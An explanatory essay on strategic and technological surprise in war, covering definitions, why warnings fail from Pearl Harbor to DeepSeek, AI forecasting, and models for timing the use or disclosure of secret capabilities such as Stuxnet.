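# Strategic Surprise from Military AI and the History of Technological Surprise in War

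## What counts as strategic surprise from technology

A state suffers technological surprise when it is caught unprepared by a new capability, the early arrival of an expected one, or a new use of something familiar. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which surrendered within days. Physicists already knew that nuclear fission might make a weapon possible, but the American programme was secret. The Defense Science Board's *Capability Surprise* (2010), a study by the Pentagon's outside advisers, lists the bomb as inconceivable to its victim.

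Improvised explosive devices, or IEDs, are home-made bombs, often hidden on a road and set off by the victim, a wire or a radio signal. Iraqi insurgents needed no secret laboratory to develop them, and American troops had already met them in Vietnam. But from 2003 the insurgents laid them in great numbers, at first largely with explosives from unguarded ammunition dumps, and the scale of the attacks caught the Department of Defense off guard.

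To judge whether a technology caused strategic surprise, it helps to ask whether it surprised anyone, whether it changed the balance of power, and whether that change lasted. The atomic bomb surprised Japan and changed the balance of power, though the American monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The roadside bomb surprised the Americans, but whether it changed the balance of power depends on how one defines power.

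### Attacks, capabilities and effects

Surprise occurs when events differ so much from the victim's expectations that the opponent gains a major advantage, according to *This Isn't the Surprise You Were Expecting* (Cancian, 2018). Cancian, a retired US Marine colonel who studies defence at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, adds that surprise is rarely total. Most victims had some inkling of what was coming but could not decide in time or acted too late.

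People usually associate strategic surprise with a surprise attack, in which the victim misjudges the place, time or motive. In 1941 the United States expected war with Japan, but not an attack on Pearl Harbor. The Soviet Union expected to fight Germany eventually, but not so soon. In 1950 American commanders saw that China could intervene in Korea but thought it would be irrational to do so.

Surprise about an enemy's capability is different from surprise about the attack itself, and in the Yom Kippur War of 1973 the two came hours apart. Israel had watched Egyptian and Syrian forces build up and had some indication that war was near. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, says the true surprise came a few hours after the opening attack, when Egyptian and Israeli forces made contact. After the victories of 1948, 1956 and 1967, Israeli commanders were confident of defeating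 the Egyptian army quickly, but they had misjudged it.

A force can also surprise its enemy by fighting in an unexpected way, with or without new equipment. This is doctrinal surprise, and the usual example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. France had more tanks than Germany and, according to Cancian, better ones. The Germans combined their tanks with motorised infantry, good communications and close air support, and advanced too fast for the French to cope. The failure of its own doctrine can surprise a force too. American air commanders believed that heavily armed bombers could reach targets deep in enemy territory without fighter escort, but found between August and October 1943 that they were wrong. They lost 120 bombers, about a fifth of the attacking force, in two raids on Schweinfurt and Regensburg.

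Doctrinal and technological surprise overlap. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study of the US Army's research programmes, classifies the same German campaign as technological surprise, describing it as an inventive use of existing resources. Both labels fit, since a new use of known equipment is often also a new way of fighting.

The strategist Colin Gray stresses that how much effect a surprise has is a separate matter from what kind of surprise it is. In *Transformation and Strategic Surprise*, Gray (2005) borrows an example from the historian Basil Liddell Hart, the British attack at Messines in June 1917. The Germans expected an attack because the British had shelled the position for more than two weeks, but the explosion of 19 mines and the weight of fire still stunned them long enough for the British to take their limited objectives. By contrast, the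 German attack on the Soviet Union in 1941 came as a surprise and did terrible damage, but distance gave the country time to recover, and a tactical and operational disaster did not become a strategic defeat.

Tactical events sometimes have strategic effects. During the Tet Offensive of 1968, American forces won the battles decisively but still came out worse, because their leaders had prepared the public so badly for an enemy able to mount such an attack. The Defense Science Board reports that the apparent inability of the United States to cope with roadside bombs, a tactical problem, similarly weakened public support for the war, and that this connection was itself a surprise. Better equipment can also have a temporary strategic effect. Japan's Zero fighter outperformed Allied aircraft by enough to give Japan dominance in the air for about a year, until the Allies developed better tactics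 and planes. Cancian holds that technological surprise does not, by itself, win wars between great powers, with nuclear weapons as the only exception.

### Two tests for "strategic"

In *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, Davis (2019) uses "strategic" only for actions of extraordinary consequence that can shift the balance of power, and he is thinking mainly of major conflict between great powers. In a note, he defines strategic warning as notice of a threat to a state's security early enough for decision makers to act on it, and strategic surprise as the failure to provide that warning.

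*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper by Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), instead defines surprise by its effect on the victim's plans. A technological development must significantly and unexpectedly invalidate core planning assumptions, and it must alter a strategic domain and thereby require a major response. It must also surprise someone who makes policy in the area, even if specialists saw it coming. Langan Riekhof and Lin can therefore call the Chinese AI model DeepSeek a strategic shock to Washington, although it shocked few AI researchers. A development can also count as a surprise when the decision maker received a warning but discounted it. Davis's wording fits such a case badly, because the warning was adequate and the surprise still happened.

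The roadside bomb is hard to classify as a strategic surprise under Davis's definition. Iraq's insurgents were not a great power, and the United States remained far stronger throughout. Davis does allow that battlefield events can have strategic effects, so the bomb could count because of its effect on American public opinion, but that takes some arguing. It easily meets the Hoover definition. American leaders had gone into Iraq on best-case assumptions about what would follow the invasion, and many of the army's support vehicles had no armour. The insurgency and its bombs showed that this planning was badly wrong. The response included crash programmes for body armour and mine-resistant vehicles, and a new Pentagon organisation devoted solely to defeating improvised explosive devices.

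That breadth has a drawback, which Langan Riekhof and Lin acknowledge. If a surprise is strategic when it warrants a major response, then the people who choose the response also partly decide whether the surprise was strategic. The two call this "a somewhat discretionary decision". A government can turn a nuisance into a strategic surprise by overreacting, or keep a real danger off the list until the damage is done by ignoring it. Even an honest judgement may come late, because strategic surprises are often not evident when they first occur, according to a memo for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States created new agencies for defence research and for space, and passed a law to boost science education. It was responding partly to a military fact, since the rocket that carried Sputnik could also have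 carried a weapon to American soil, and partly to public alarm, but the size of the response does not show how much was due to each.

The Hoover definition also excludes a kind of case that Davis's can include. In the Second World War, British codebreakers read German messages encrypted with the Enigma cipher machine, and the National Academies credit the resulting intelligence with giving the Allies the strategic upper hand. Britain kept the method secret until the 1970s. German commanders continued to trust the machine, so they did not abandon any planning assumptions or mount a major response. Under a strict reading of the Hoover definition, then, the codebreaking was not a strategic surprise, even though it was one of the most valuable secrets of the war.

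The Hoover definition is still more useful for studying how states react and recover. It defines strategic surprise as an unexpected development that overturns the assumptions behind a state's security planning and forces a major response. A large response shows only that the surprised state was alarmed, so establishing whether the balance of power shifted requires separate evidence.

### Where in a technology's life surprise arises

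Langan Riekhof and Lin sort technological surprises by the stage at which they occur, from the first discovery to consequences decades later. Many of their examples are civilian, but military history has a case for nearly every stage.

The emergence of revolutionary science or technology is the rarest kind of surprise. The National Academies give stealth aircraft as a military example. In the 1970s a secret American programme set out to build aircraft that could evade Soviet radar. It produced the F-117, which played a decisive part in the 1991 Gulf War. But the underlying science was not an American secret, since the design built on pioneering work by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev.

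Sometimes the victim expects the technology but misjudges when it will arrive. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than American intelligence thought likely, and the shock helped push the United States towards thermonuclear weapons. Surprise can also come from a new use for a product anyone can buy. In Ukraine, soldiers used small quadcopter drones, which hobbyists had bought for aerial photography, to direct artillery and drop grenades.

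Diffusion is the spread of a technology and the skill to use it from its first users to others. It causes surprise when it happens faster or goes further than anyone planned for. In 2006 the Lebanese militia Hezbollah stalled the Israeli army with mines, IEDs and anti-tank guided missiles. The missiles were widely available, and Israel had discounted what they could do to its armour.

Langan Riekhof and Lin give only civilian examples of delayed effects, such as the printing press, which took more than half a century to spread across Europe and longer still to upset political power. A clear military counterpart is hard to name. Perhaps armies look for the consequences of a weapon sooner than societies do, or perhaps people no longer call an effect a surprise when it takes fifty years to appear.

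The remaining stage covers combined effects, which depend on a combination of several technologies or social changes. The German campaign of 1940 is also an example of this. Britain, France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States all experimented with aircraft, tanks and radios between the wars, but only Germany had combined them into a new operational capability before the fighting began. The campaign therefore counts as a doctrinal surprise, a new application and a combined effect. Langan Riekhof and Lin say that real cases may span several categories or move between them.

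The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, gave an earlier list to a symposium whose proceedings were published as the National Academies' *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow’s Warfighter*. Participants there soon found that nobody had a standard definition. Much like the Hoover list, the agency's includes breakthroughs, unexpectedly fast development and innovative applications, but it also has a separate entry for secret progress that later comes to light. At the end of the Cold War, for instance, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had kept producing biological agents despite having promised more than 21 years earlier to stop. The technology was old, but the Americans had been wrong about whether anyone was still using it.

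The literature tends to find that surprise comes more often from unexpected uses of known technology than from the emergence of new technology. Gray thought technological surprise improbable and the surprising use of common technologies almost certain. Langan Riekhof and Lin consider surprise from emergence less likely now that so much research is public. The Defense Science Board examined fourteen historical cases and reported that the technology was already known in every one. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the panel was studying operational surprise, did not claim that its selection was comprehensive, and included events such as Tet and the 1983 truck bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut, which involved no new technology. "Known" also meant known to specialists. Physicists understood fission in 1945, but their knowledge did not prepare Japan's leaders for Hiroshima.

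### Military AI and frontier AI

Much of the AI in military use is narrow, meaning that it does one job. Davis's main example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied image recognition to large volumes of surveillance data, at first to help find Islamic State fighters. Developers of such software typically show a neural network many labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers until it labels new pictures correctly. The resulting program can mark a truck in a video frame but cannot plan a route or read a report. Drone navigation software is similarly limited to turning readings from cameras and other sensors into steering commands. Such a system works as an improved part of a weapon or a headquarters, and an enemy can attack it as they would any other part. Davis notes that misleading data easily fools image recognition, and that camouflage and decoys make its task harder.

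A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, computer code and often images, then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. The same model can then write software, translate an intercepted message or look for weaknesses in a computer network. An AI agent is such a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and software that runs it in a loop. The model issues an action, receives the result and issues the next action until it completes the task or someone stops it. Davis, writing in 2019, contrasted narrow AI with a general AI that would recreate the functions of the human brain, and judged them to be far apart. Frontier models fit neither category well. For military purposes they resemble a general-purpose technology such as electricity, which improves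 many activities instead of forming one weapon. An army that buys a target recogniser knows roughly which task it will perform, but the developers of a frontier model discover some of its abilities only by testing it after training, and those abilities may surprise them too.

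## Why warning fails

A warning protects a state only if it reaches someone with the power to act and that person believes it. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes how the strategist Thomas Mahnken divides this process into steps. An enemy does something, and intelligence services either observe it or miss it. Analysts interpret the intelligence, rightly or wrongly. Decision makers then act or hold back, and those who act may choose the wrong action. Before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the Americans lost part of the warning at each step.

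### From the first sign to the decision

American intelligence collection had a serious gap before Pearl Harbor. According to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, the Navy's codebreakers in Hawaii broke JN-25, a key Japanese naval code, only after months of work following the attack. Before the attack, analysts tried to locate the Japanese carriers from their radio traffic. A week before it, Japan changed its call signs, and the carriers sailed towards Hawaii in radio silence while stations on land sent false messages. Edward Layton, a naval intelligence officer, assumed that the carriers were still in home waters. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a mathematical study of the case, treats the silence as considerable evidence, which analysts misread.

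Analysts also have to separate signals, which point to the real danger, from noise, the many signs that point elsewhere or mean nothing. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), found that some important signs disappeared among others pointing to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Much of this noise was accurate, since Japan did attack southward as well. The Navy Department's "war warning" of 27 November, reproduced in OLLI at George Mason University's *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as targets, but not Hawaii.

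People interpret ambiguous signs according to what they already expect. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed "a poverty of expectations" more than any lack of skill in reading signals. American officers had imagined such an attack. War games at the Naval War College had opened with a carrier raid on Pearl Harbor, and in December 1940 the admiral commanding naval forces in Hawaii had warned of one. Yet *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) recounts that senior officers refused to run such a game in 1941 because they thought the scenario too improbable. About an hour before the attack, Army radar operators detected approaching aircraft, but the duty officer took them for American B-17 bombers and told the operators to disregard them.

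Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli intelligence analysts relied on "the Concept", a checklist of what they thought Egypt would need before attacking: long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter a counterattack. Israel therefore watched Egyptian airfields for signs of a coming bombing campaign, but Egypt planned to cross the Suez Canal without one. Copple writes that Egypt also held yearly exercises near the canal, and that Israeli analysts came to regard the troop movements as routine. Two days before the attack, Egypt dismissed some of the reservists it had called up.

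A correct reading of intelligence is of little use if it doesn't reach the people who need it. In Hawaii, the Navy did not tell the Army's intelligence staff about its war warning or that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, which often means that a country expects to leave its embassies within days. The Army withheld from the Navy a report about coded weather broadcasts, though the report proved false. Both services were following orders to protect their sources by telling as few people as possible.

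The two commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Kimmel and General Short, knew of the war warning but waited for clearer information. Wohlstetter later wrote that warning is inseparable from decision, and Schelling thought that people seldom rise to an occasion until they are sure it has come, by which time it is usually too late. SKMurphy's blog post *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) describes a case in which people became certain in time to take some action. The passengers of United Flight 93 on 11 September 2001 knew of three earlier crashes, so they could tell that theirs was not an ordinary hijacking.

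In *Surprise Attack*, the political scientist Richard Betts argues that surprise attacks succeed mostly because political leaders disbelieve the warnings that intelligence services usually give them. The Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022 supports his argument. American and British intelligence warned their governments three months ahead, and Russia set up field hospitals near the border days before the invasion, but Germany and France still refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious. Pearl Harbor fits less well, because junior officers and analysts misread or withheld signs that might have changed the commanders' minds. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) avoids blaming only one group by grading a warning separately on its analysis, its communication and leaders' willingness to listen. By that standard, the analysis in 2022 was excellent, but leaders in Paris and Berlin were unwilling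 to listen.

### False alarms and rare threats

Leaders who disbelieve a warning can be reasonable. Suppose a threat has a 1% chance of being real, and an indicator catches 90% of real threats but also raises an alarm in 5% of the cases where there is no threat. An alarm then has only about a 15% chance of being right, although most people would guess that it is probably right.

In 10,000 cases of this kind, 100 threats are real and the indicator catches 90 of them. The other 9,900 cases are harmless, but 5% of them, or 495, also set off the alarm. There are thus 585 alarms, of which only 90 are real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

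P(real threat | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

About 85 alarms in 100 are false because harmless cases so greatly outnumber real ones. A government that called up its reserves every time would damage its economy and soon lose the public's patience, so officials learn to wait. But a real threat is fifteen times as likely after an alarm as before it. If acting would prevent a loss more than six and a half times as large as the damage done by acting, the government should act, even though the alarm is probably false. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* makes a similar point about Pearl Harbor, where the probability of any particular attack was fairly low but the consequences were so grave that this kind of reasoning might still have helped the commanders.

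A second alarm from an independent indicator of the same quality raises the chance of a real threat from 15% to about 77%. The second indicator adds little if one deception can trigger or silence both. Deception can also make false alarms more common. If an enemy's regular exercises raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 30%, as Egypt's might have done, a single alarm means only about a 3% chance of a real threat.

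The calculation treats the 1% as fixed, but an enemy can choose to attack in the way its victim thinks least likely. Michael Handel, a scholar of strategy and intelligence, described the paradox that an operation becomes less risky when the victim dismisses it as too risky to attempt. *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz, 2024) applies this to the Hamas attack on Israel in 2023. Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of the plan at least a year ahead, and border monitors reported Hamas units rehearsing breaches of the fence. Days before the attack, Israel judged that Hamas could break through in no more than a few places, but Hamas broke through in about thirty. Israeli officers were right that the plan would fail against an alert army, but they had not asked what would happen if the army was not ready.

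### Warning of a technology

Handel also wrote separately about technological surprise, which poses a different problem of warning. An attack depends on a decision that a few leaders can hide, postpone or cancel, so analysts must guess at intentions. A new weapon usually takes years to develop and rests on science that the victim's own researchers can study. Handel therefore thought it prudent for a country to assume that its enemy knows as much as it does. He wrote that important weapons tend to emerge on more than one side at once because of "the universal logic of science".

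Handel's example, which the National Academies repeat, is chaff, the metallic material that British bombers dropped to confuse German radar in the Second World War. The Germans knew how it worked and had tested a similar device, but they stopped their programme for fear that the British would learn of it and develop a countermeasure. The British used chaff anyway, and Handel believed that Germany lost its air defence because it had stopped the programme. Germany did not need a spy to discover the danger, because its own engineers had already demonstrated it.

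A state can also have the knowledge it needs and fail to use it. *Technological Surprise in War* (Handel, 1987) opens with a quotation about the gap between inventors, who do not know what soldiers want, and soldiers, who do not know what science could give them. Because of this gap, technical warning can fail for reasons that have little to do with enemy secrecy. The people who understand a device may not see why it matters to the state, and those responsible for the state's security may never hear of it.

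### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released its general model V3 in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. According to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, the company claimed that R1 outperformed o1, a reasoning model from the American company OpenAI, on several tests, and that DeepSeek's models had cost far less to develop. The public learned the news through DeepSeek's free chatbot app. On 27 January shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 18%, erasing $589 billion of market value, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

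American policymakers had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale, partly because US export controls limited its access to advanced chips. Langan Riekhof and Lin say Chinese engineers responded with hardware-aware software, tailored to get more out of the chips they had. The technique had existed for decades but fell out of favour while computing power was getting cheaper. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) attributes DeepSeek's success to many incremental improvements and shrewd buying of hardware, with no single breakthrough. DeepSeek still needed sophisticated chips and got them through gaps and delays in the controls, so the episode was a poor test of whether such controls can work. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, add that effective restrictions on AI chips had begun only in October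 2023.

Anyone who looked could see China's progress in AI, because researchers had published papers and filed patents, and companies had released products. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found that the 31 main contributors to DeepSeek's work averaged more than 1,500 citations. Yet a participant in Washington's AI debates reports in *How DC Missed DeepSeek* (From the New World) never hearing anyone there mention the company in 2024, and estimates that common technical knowledge takes about two years to reach the capital. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame a lack of regular contact between officials and researchers. If they are right, the warning failed because of how information was passed on and interpreted, even though collecting it would have required little more than reading.

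Other accounts contradict Langan Riekhof and Lin's view that the release shocked few AI researchers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek* (2025) says the app stunned many researchers, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that DeepSeek surprised both researchers and security officials. None of these sources includes a survey, and "researchers" covers both people who follow Chinese papers closely and people who hardly read them. Some may also have expected a strong Chinese model but not such a low price. According to The Washington Times, OpenAI had told senior officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competition. An official who believed this should have expected a competitor, though not necessarily a Chinese one, to match OpenAI's models within about half a year.

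Langan Riekhof and Lin present DeepSeek as a model case of strategic surprise. It certainly surprised policymakers and upset one of their planning assumptions, but whether it forced a major response is doubtful. From the New World reports that Washington's talking points stayed the same, with the same attention to export controls and infrastructure.

The release of DeepSeek's R1 probably does not meet Davis's stricter definition. Decision makers seem to have lacked timely notice, but a competitive model and a fall in share prices do not show that the balance of power shifted. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* also rejects the comparison with Sputnik, although it regards R1 as the start of a new chapter in the competition. At about the same time, three other Chinese laboratories announced models that they claimed could match o1, so one of them might well have given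 Washington a similar shock if DeepSeek had never existed.

### The record of AI forecasts

DeepSeek showed that policymakers had misjudged who could build advanced AI. Forecasters have also misjudged how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction on many subjects) and compares them with results. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute concludes that recent results on benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems for AI, suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. American intelligence similarly underestimated Soviet progress toward the atomic bomb of 1949.

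The longer-term forecasts remain unresolved. In the institute's survey from April and May 2026, published as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To meet the survey's demanding definition, an AI would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Fast progress on benchmarks is some reason to suspect that these dates are too late, but test problems are easier to score than whole occupations, and the remaining work may be harder than the work already done.

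A forecast of slow progress makes every later warning less credible. In the example above, experts put the starting probability of a real threat at 1%, so an alarm raised it to only 15%. If their estimate was too cautious and the correct figure was 5%, the same alarm would raise it to 49%.

### Methods of anticipating surprise

Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend that governments continuously scan a wide range of sources, including academic papers, patents and commercial activity. This would probably have brought DeepSeek to official attention sooner. But wider scanning produces more false alarms. Suppose an office uses the indicator from the example to track 1,000 developments, ten of which are real threats. It can expect nine true alarms and about fifty false ones. Langan Riekhof and Lin accept that the real difficulty is sorting through the material, which scanning does not solve.

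A red team is a group that plays the adversary. Langan Riekhof and Lin propose a version in which scientists and engineers work under a rival's constraints and try to build what the rival might build. A team without access to the best chips could plausibly have come up with hardware-aware software before January 2025. Such exercises fail when the players know too little about the other side and act as they themselves would. Even a successful exercise can change nothing, as happened with the war games about Pearl Harbor.

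Israel has long used devil's advocates, whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. After 1973 an official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, called for more dissent in intelligence analysis, yet the same kind of complacency returned in 2023. Colleagues may find it easy to discount someone whose job is to disagree, though contrarians may still be useful, since any surprises they have prevented are hard to count. Langan Riekhof and Lin would place a devil's advocate among policymakers, to press for contingency plans against unlikely events. That is a better place for one if Betts is right that warnings usually fail with leaders. Langan Riekhof and Lin also want reviews after a surprise to cover why policymakers did not prepare, because a narrow focus on intelligence failure lets policymakers escape blame.

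AI tools could help with much of this. Langan Riekhof and Lin expect them to generate more scenarios and rerun war games in minutes, which would leave more time to prepare decision makers. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI in *AI and International Security*, list states' ability to understand their strategic environment as one of the main things AI will affect. OpenAI sells the technology, so it has a commercial interest in that view.

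Brenner, a former inspector general of the National Security Agency, is more sceptical. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), he expects AI to improve short-term political forecasts and strategic planning but not to end surprise. Useful data about a secretive state such as North Korea is hard to collect, and adversaries can use AI to produce false data in bulk. Brenner also thinks an AI system trained on history would tend to repeat the mistake CIA analysts made in 1962. After 38 days without U-2 photographs of Cuba, they wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before.

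The Cuban example shows that AI could share a human weakness, but it doesn't show that AI would do worse than the humans did. An AI tool that only cut the example's false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the probability that an alarm is real from 15% to 48%. That would be a great improvement, although the indicator would still miss one real threat in ten and more than half its alarms would be false.

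Brenner's deeper objection is that governments, unlike the weather, react to one another's forecasts and adjust their plans. An enemy that learns which signs an AI system monitors can hide or fake them. Leaders can still disbelieve a better estimate. Brenner also suspects that agreement among a government's competing AI systems would make surprise more likely, presumably because nobody would then prepare for any other outcome.

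I find no answer to this objection in better analysis alone, but a state can make it cheaper to act on a doubtful warning.

Copple wants planners to act on ambiguous warning instead of waiting for certainty, judging by an adversary's posture and readiness for war. A 15% chance of attack can easily justify dispersing aircraft or sending up a patrol, though it would rarely justify mobilising a whole army. Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest preparing responses to technological threats in advance, for instance to quantum computers that could break today's encryption. Finkel goes further in *On Flexibility*, arguing that prediction has failed as the basis for planning forces against technological and doctrinal surprise.

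## When a state uses or reveals a secret capability

A state that holds a secret weapon, or has broken an enemy's code, must decide when to use it. The capability can surprise an opponent only while it is secret, but using it shows the opponent what to guard against. Waiting is also risky, because the opponent may discover the secret or new equipment may make it useless. Britain faced this choice with Enigma, since acting too openly on decrypted messages might have led Germany to change its ciphers. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) notes that historians dispute one account, in which Britain let German bombers destroy Coventry in 1940 to protect the source.

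### The timing models

Axelrod, a political scientist, saw the same problem in double agents, cracked codes, spies and new weapons. He illustrated it with a dice game in which the player pays to keep rolling and can cash in any roll. On average, a player who holds out for a three or better wins $8.25, one who always takes the first roll wins $7, and one who insists on a six loses $3. The best policy is to set a threshold, let smaller occasions pass, and act on the first one that meets it.

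Axelrod also warned that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. An opponent saving a deception for that moment has every reason to behave predictably until then. He added that better observation technology might increase the potential for deception, presumably because people trust what they can see.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the idea to attacks on computer systems. Many of these rely on zero-day exploits, which take advantage of software flaws that nobody has yet made public. The model uses these quantities, with one year as the usual period:

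- V is the value of the capability to its owner.
- T is the threshold, the lowest stakes at which the owner will use it.
- p is the chance that the stakes reach T in a given year. Axelrod and Iliev write it as Pr(s ≥ T), where s is the current stakes.
- G is the average gain when they do.
- w is the discount factor. If w is 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain now.
- S is stealth, the chance that the capability will still work next year if the owner uses it now. The word has nothing to do with radar here.
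- P is persistence, the chance that it will still work next year if the owner leaves it unused.

The value is then:

V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

In a year when the stakes are high enough, the owner collects G and keeps a capability that survives with probability S. In any other year the owner collects nothing, and the capability survives with probability P. V appears on both sides because a capability that survives is worth as much next year as it is now. Solving for V gives:

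V = pG / (1 − wP + pw(P − S))

Suppose a die roll sets each year's stakes and the gain equals the roll. Let w be 0.9 and S be 0.2, so that the capability usually works only once. An owner who waits for a four or better acts in half of all years (p = 0.5) and gains five on average (G = 5). If P is 0.9, V is 2.5 / (0.19 + 0.315), or about 4.95. The other thresholds work out as follows:

| Use the capability at | V if P = 0.9 | V if P = 0.5 |
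|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| 2 or more | 4.66 | **4.30** |
| 3 or more | 4.92 | 4.11 |
| 4 or more | **4.95** | 3.65 |
| 5 or more | 4.58 | 2.86 |
| 6 only | 3.39 | 1.68 |

The owner should use the capability when the prize is worth more than what the owner gives up by using it. Use lowers the capability's chance of survival from P to S, so the owner gives up w(P − S)V. When persistence is high, with P at 0.9, that loss is about 3.1, and the owner should wait for a four. When P is 0.5, the loss is only about 1.2 because the capability would probably have been lost anyway, so the owner should settle for a two.

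High stealth also favours early use, because the owner can expect to use the capability again. In Axelrod and Iliev's table, which sets persistence at 0.8, the best threshold falls from three to one as stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.7. Rare but enormous stakes favour waiting. If the six faces of the die were worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner in the high-persistence example should wait for at least 16. Axelrod and Iliev think international affairs are more like this second die. They warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when little is at stake, because an opponent may be saving a better capability.

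### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that infected the control system of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel. The worm sped up some centrifuges in short bursts, which damaged but did not destroy them, and kept the control panel from showing the change. It went undetected for 17 months.

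Axelrod and Iliev conclude that Stuxnet had comparatively good stealth. They think its persistence was probably low, because it depended on four zero-day exploits. The stakes were also high, since delaying Iran's programme was worth most before Iran could make a nuclear weapon. All three factors favour immediate use, and the attackers seem to have used Stuxnet as soon as they could.

This is a weak test of the model. Every factor favoured early use, so the case can't show which mattered, and attackers who had never thought about persistence might have done the same. The estimate of low persistence is also doubtful. Axelrod and Iliev report that people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years. If each of Stuxnet's four flaws had a 95% chance of staying undiscovered for three years, independently of the others, all four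 would have had about a 93% chance of lasting one year. Upgrades at the plant could have closed the flaws sooner, so the true figure may have been lower, but the number of exploits alone does not establish that.

The attack probably delayed Iran by about six months. Then the code escaped from the plant, which the attackers apparently had not expected. Its escape alerted operators of industrial systems elsewhere and weakened the norm against cyber sabotage. Axelrod and Iliev say the estimate of G should have included both effects. Soon afterwards, Iran launched its own wave of attacks, one of which reached 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco.

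Axelrod and Iliev also describe a state that they think acted too soon. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near disputed islands. China controlled 97% of the world's exports of rare earths, which are used in electronics and cars, and it stopped exporting them. Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, and Axelrod and Iliev judge that China gave up a long-lasting advantage for a small gain. Their judgement looks less secure now, because China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025 and foreign manufacturers ran short, which suggests that opponents may take many years to repair a weakness even after they learn of it.

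### Revealing a capability to deter

A state can also benefit from revealing a capability, because a weapon can deter only opponents who know about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses "clandestine capabilities", which, unlike a new tank, may stop working once the opponent learns of them. In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the ability. Claiming to have such a capability seldom helps, because an opponent has little reason to believe the claim without proof.

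Green and Long advise governments deciding whether to reveal a capability to ask whether it is unique and how easily the opponent could counter it. Their example of a capability to conceal is Canopy Wing, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for interfering with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The evidence for it comes from East German intelligence. The capability would have been hard to replace, and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly cheaply. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration revealed its interception of Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The interception method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

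Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), reaches the same general conclusion, that states are more likely to signal a capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when the opponent may be unable to respond. In the timing model, an opponent that is slow to respond corresponds to high stealth. The model has no variable for uniqueness, because it treats each capability as the only one its owner has. In practice, losing one of five ways to enter a network does much less harm than losing the only one.

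A state can reveal a capability and still protect some of its secrecy by deceiving rivals about how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its radar-evading aircraft worked while apparently feeding them false information about how. By 1988 the CIA believed that knowing the aircraft worked had helped the Soviets anticipate the threat, but the agency had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that a partial disclosure can provoke a rival into spending money on defences against a capability it only partly understands.

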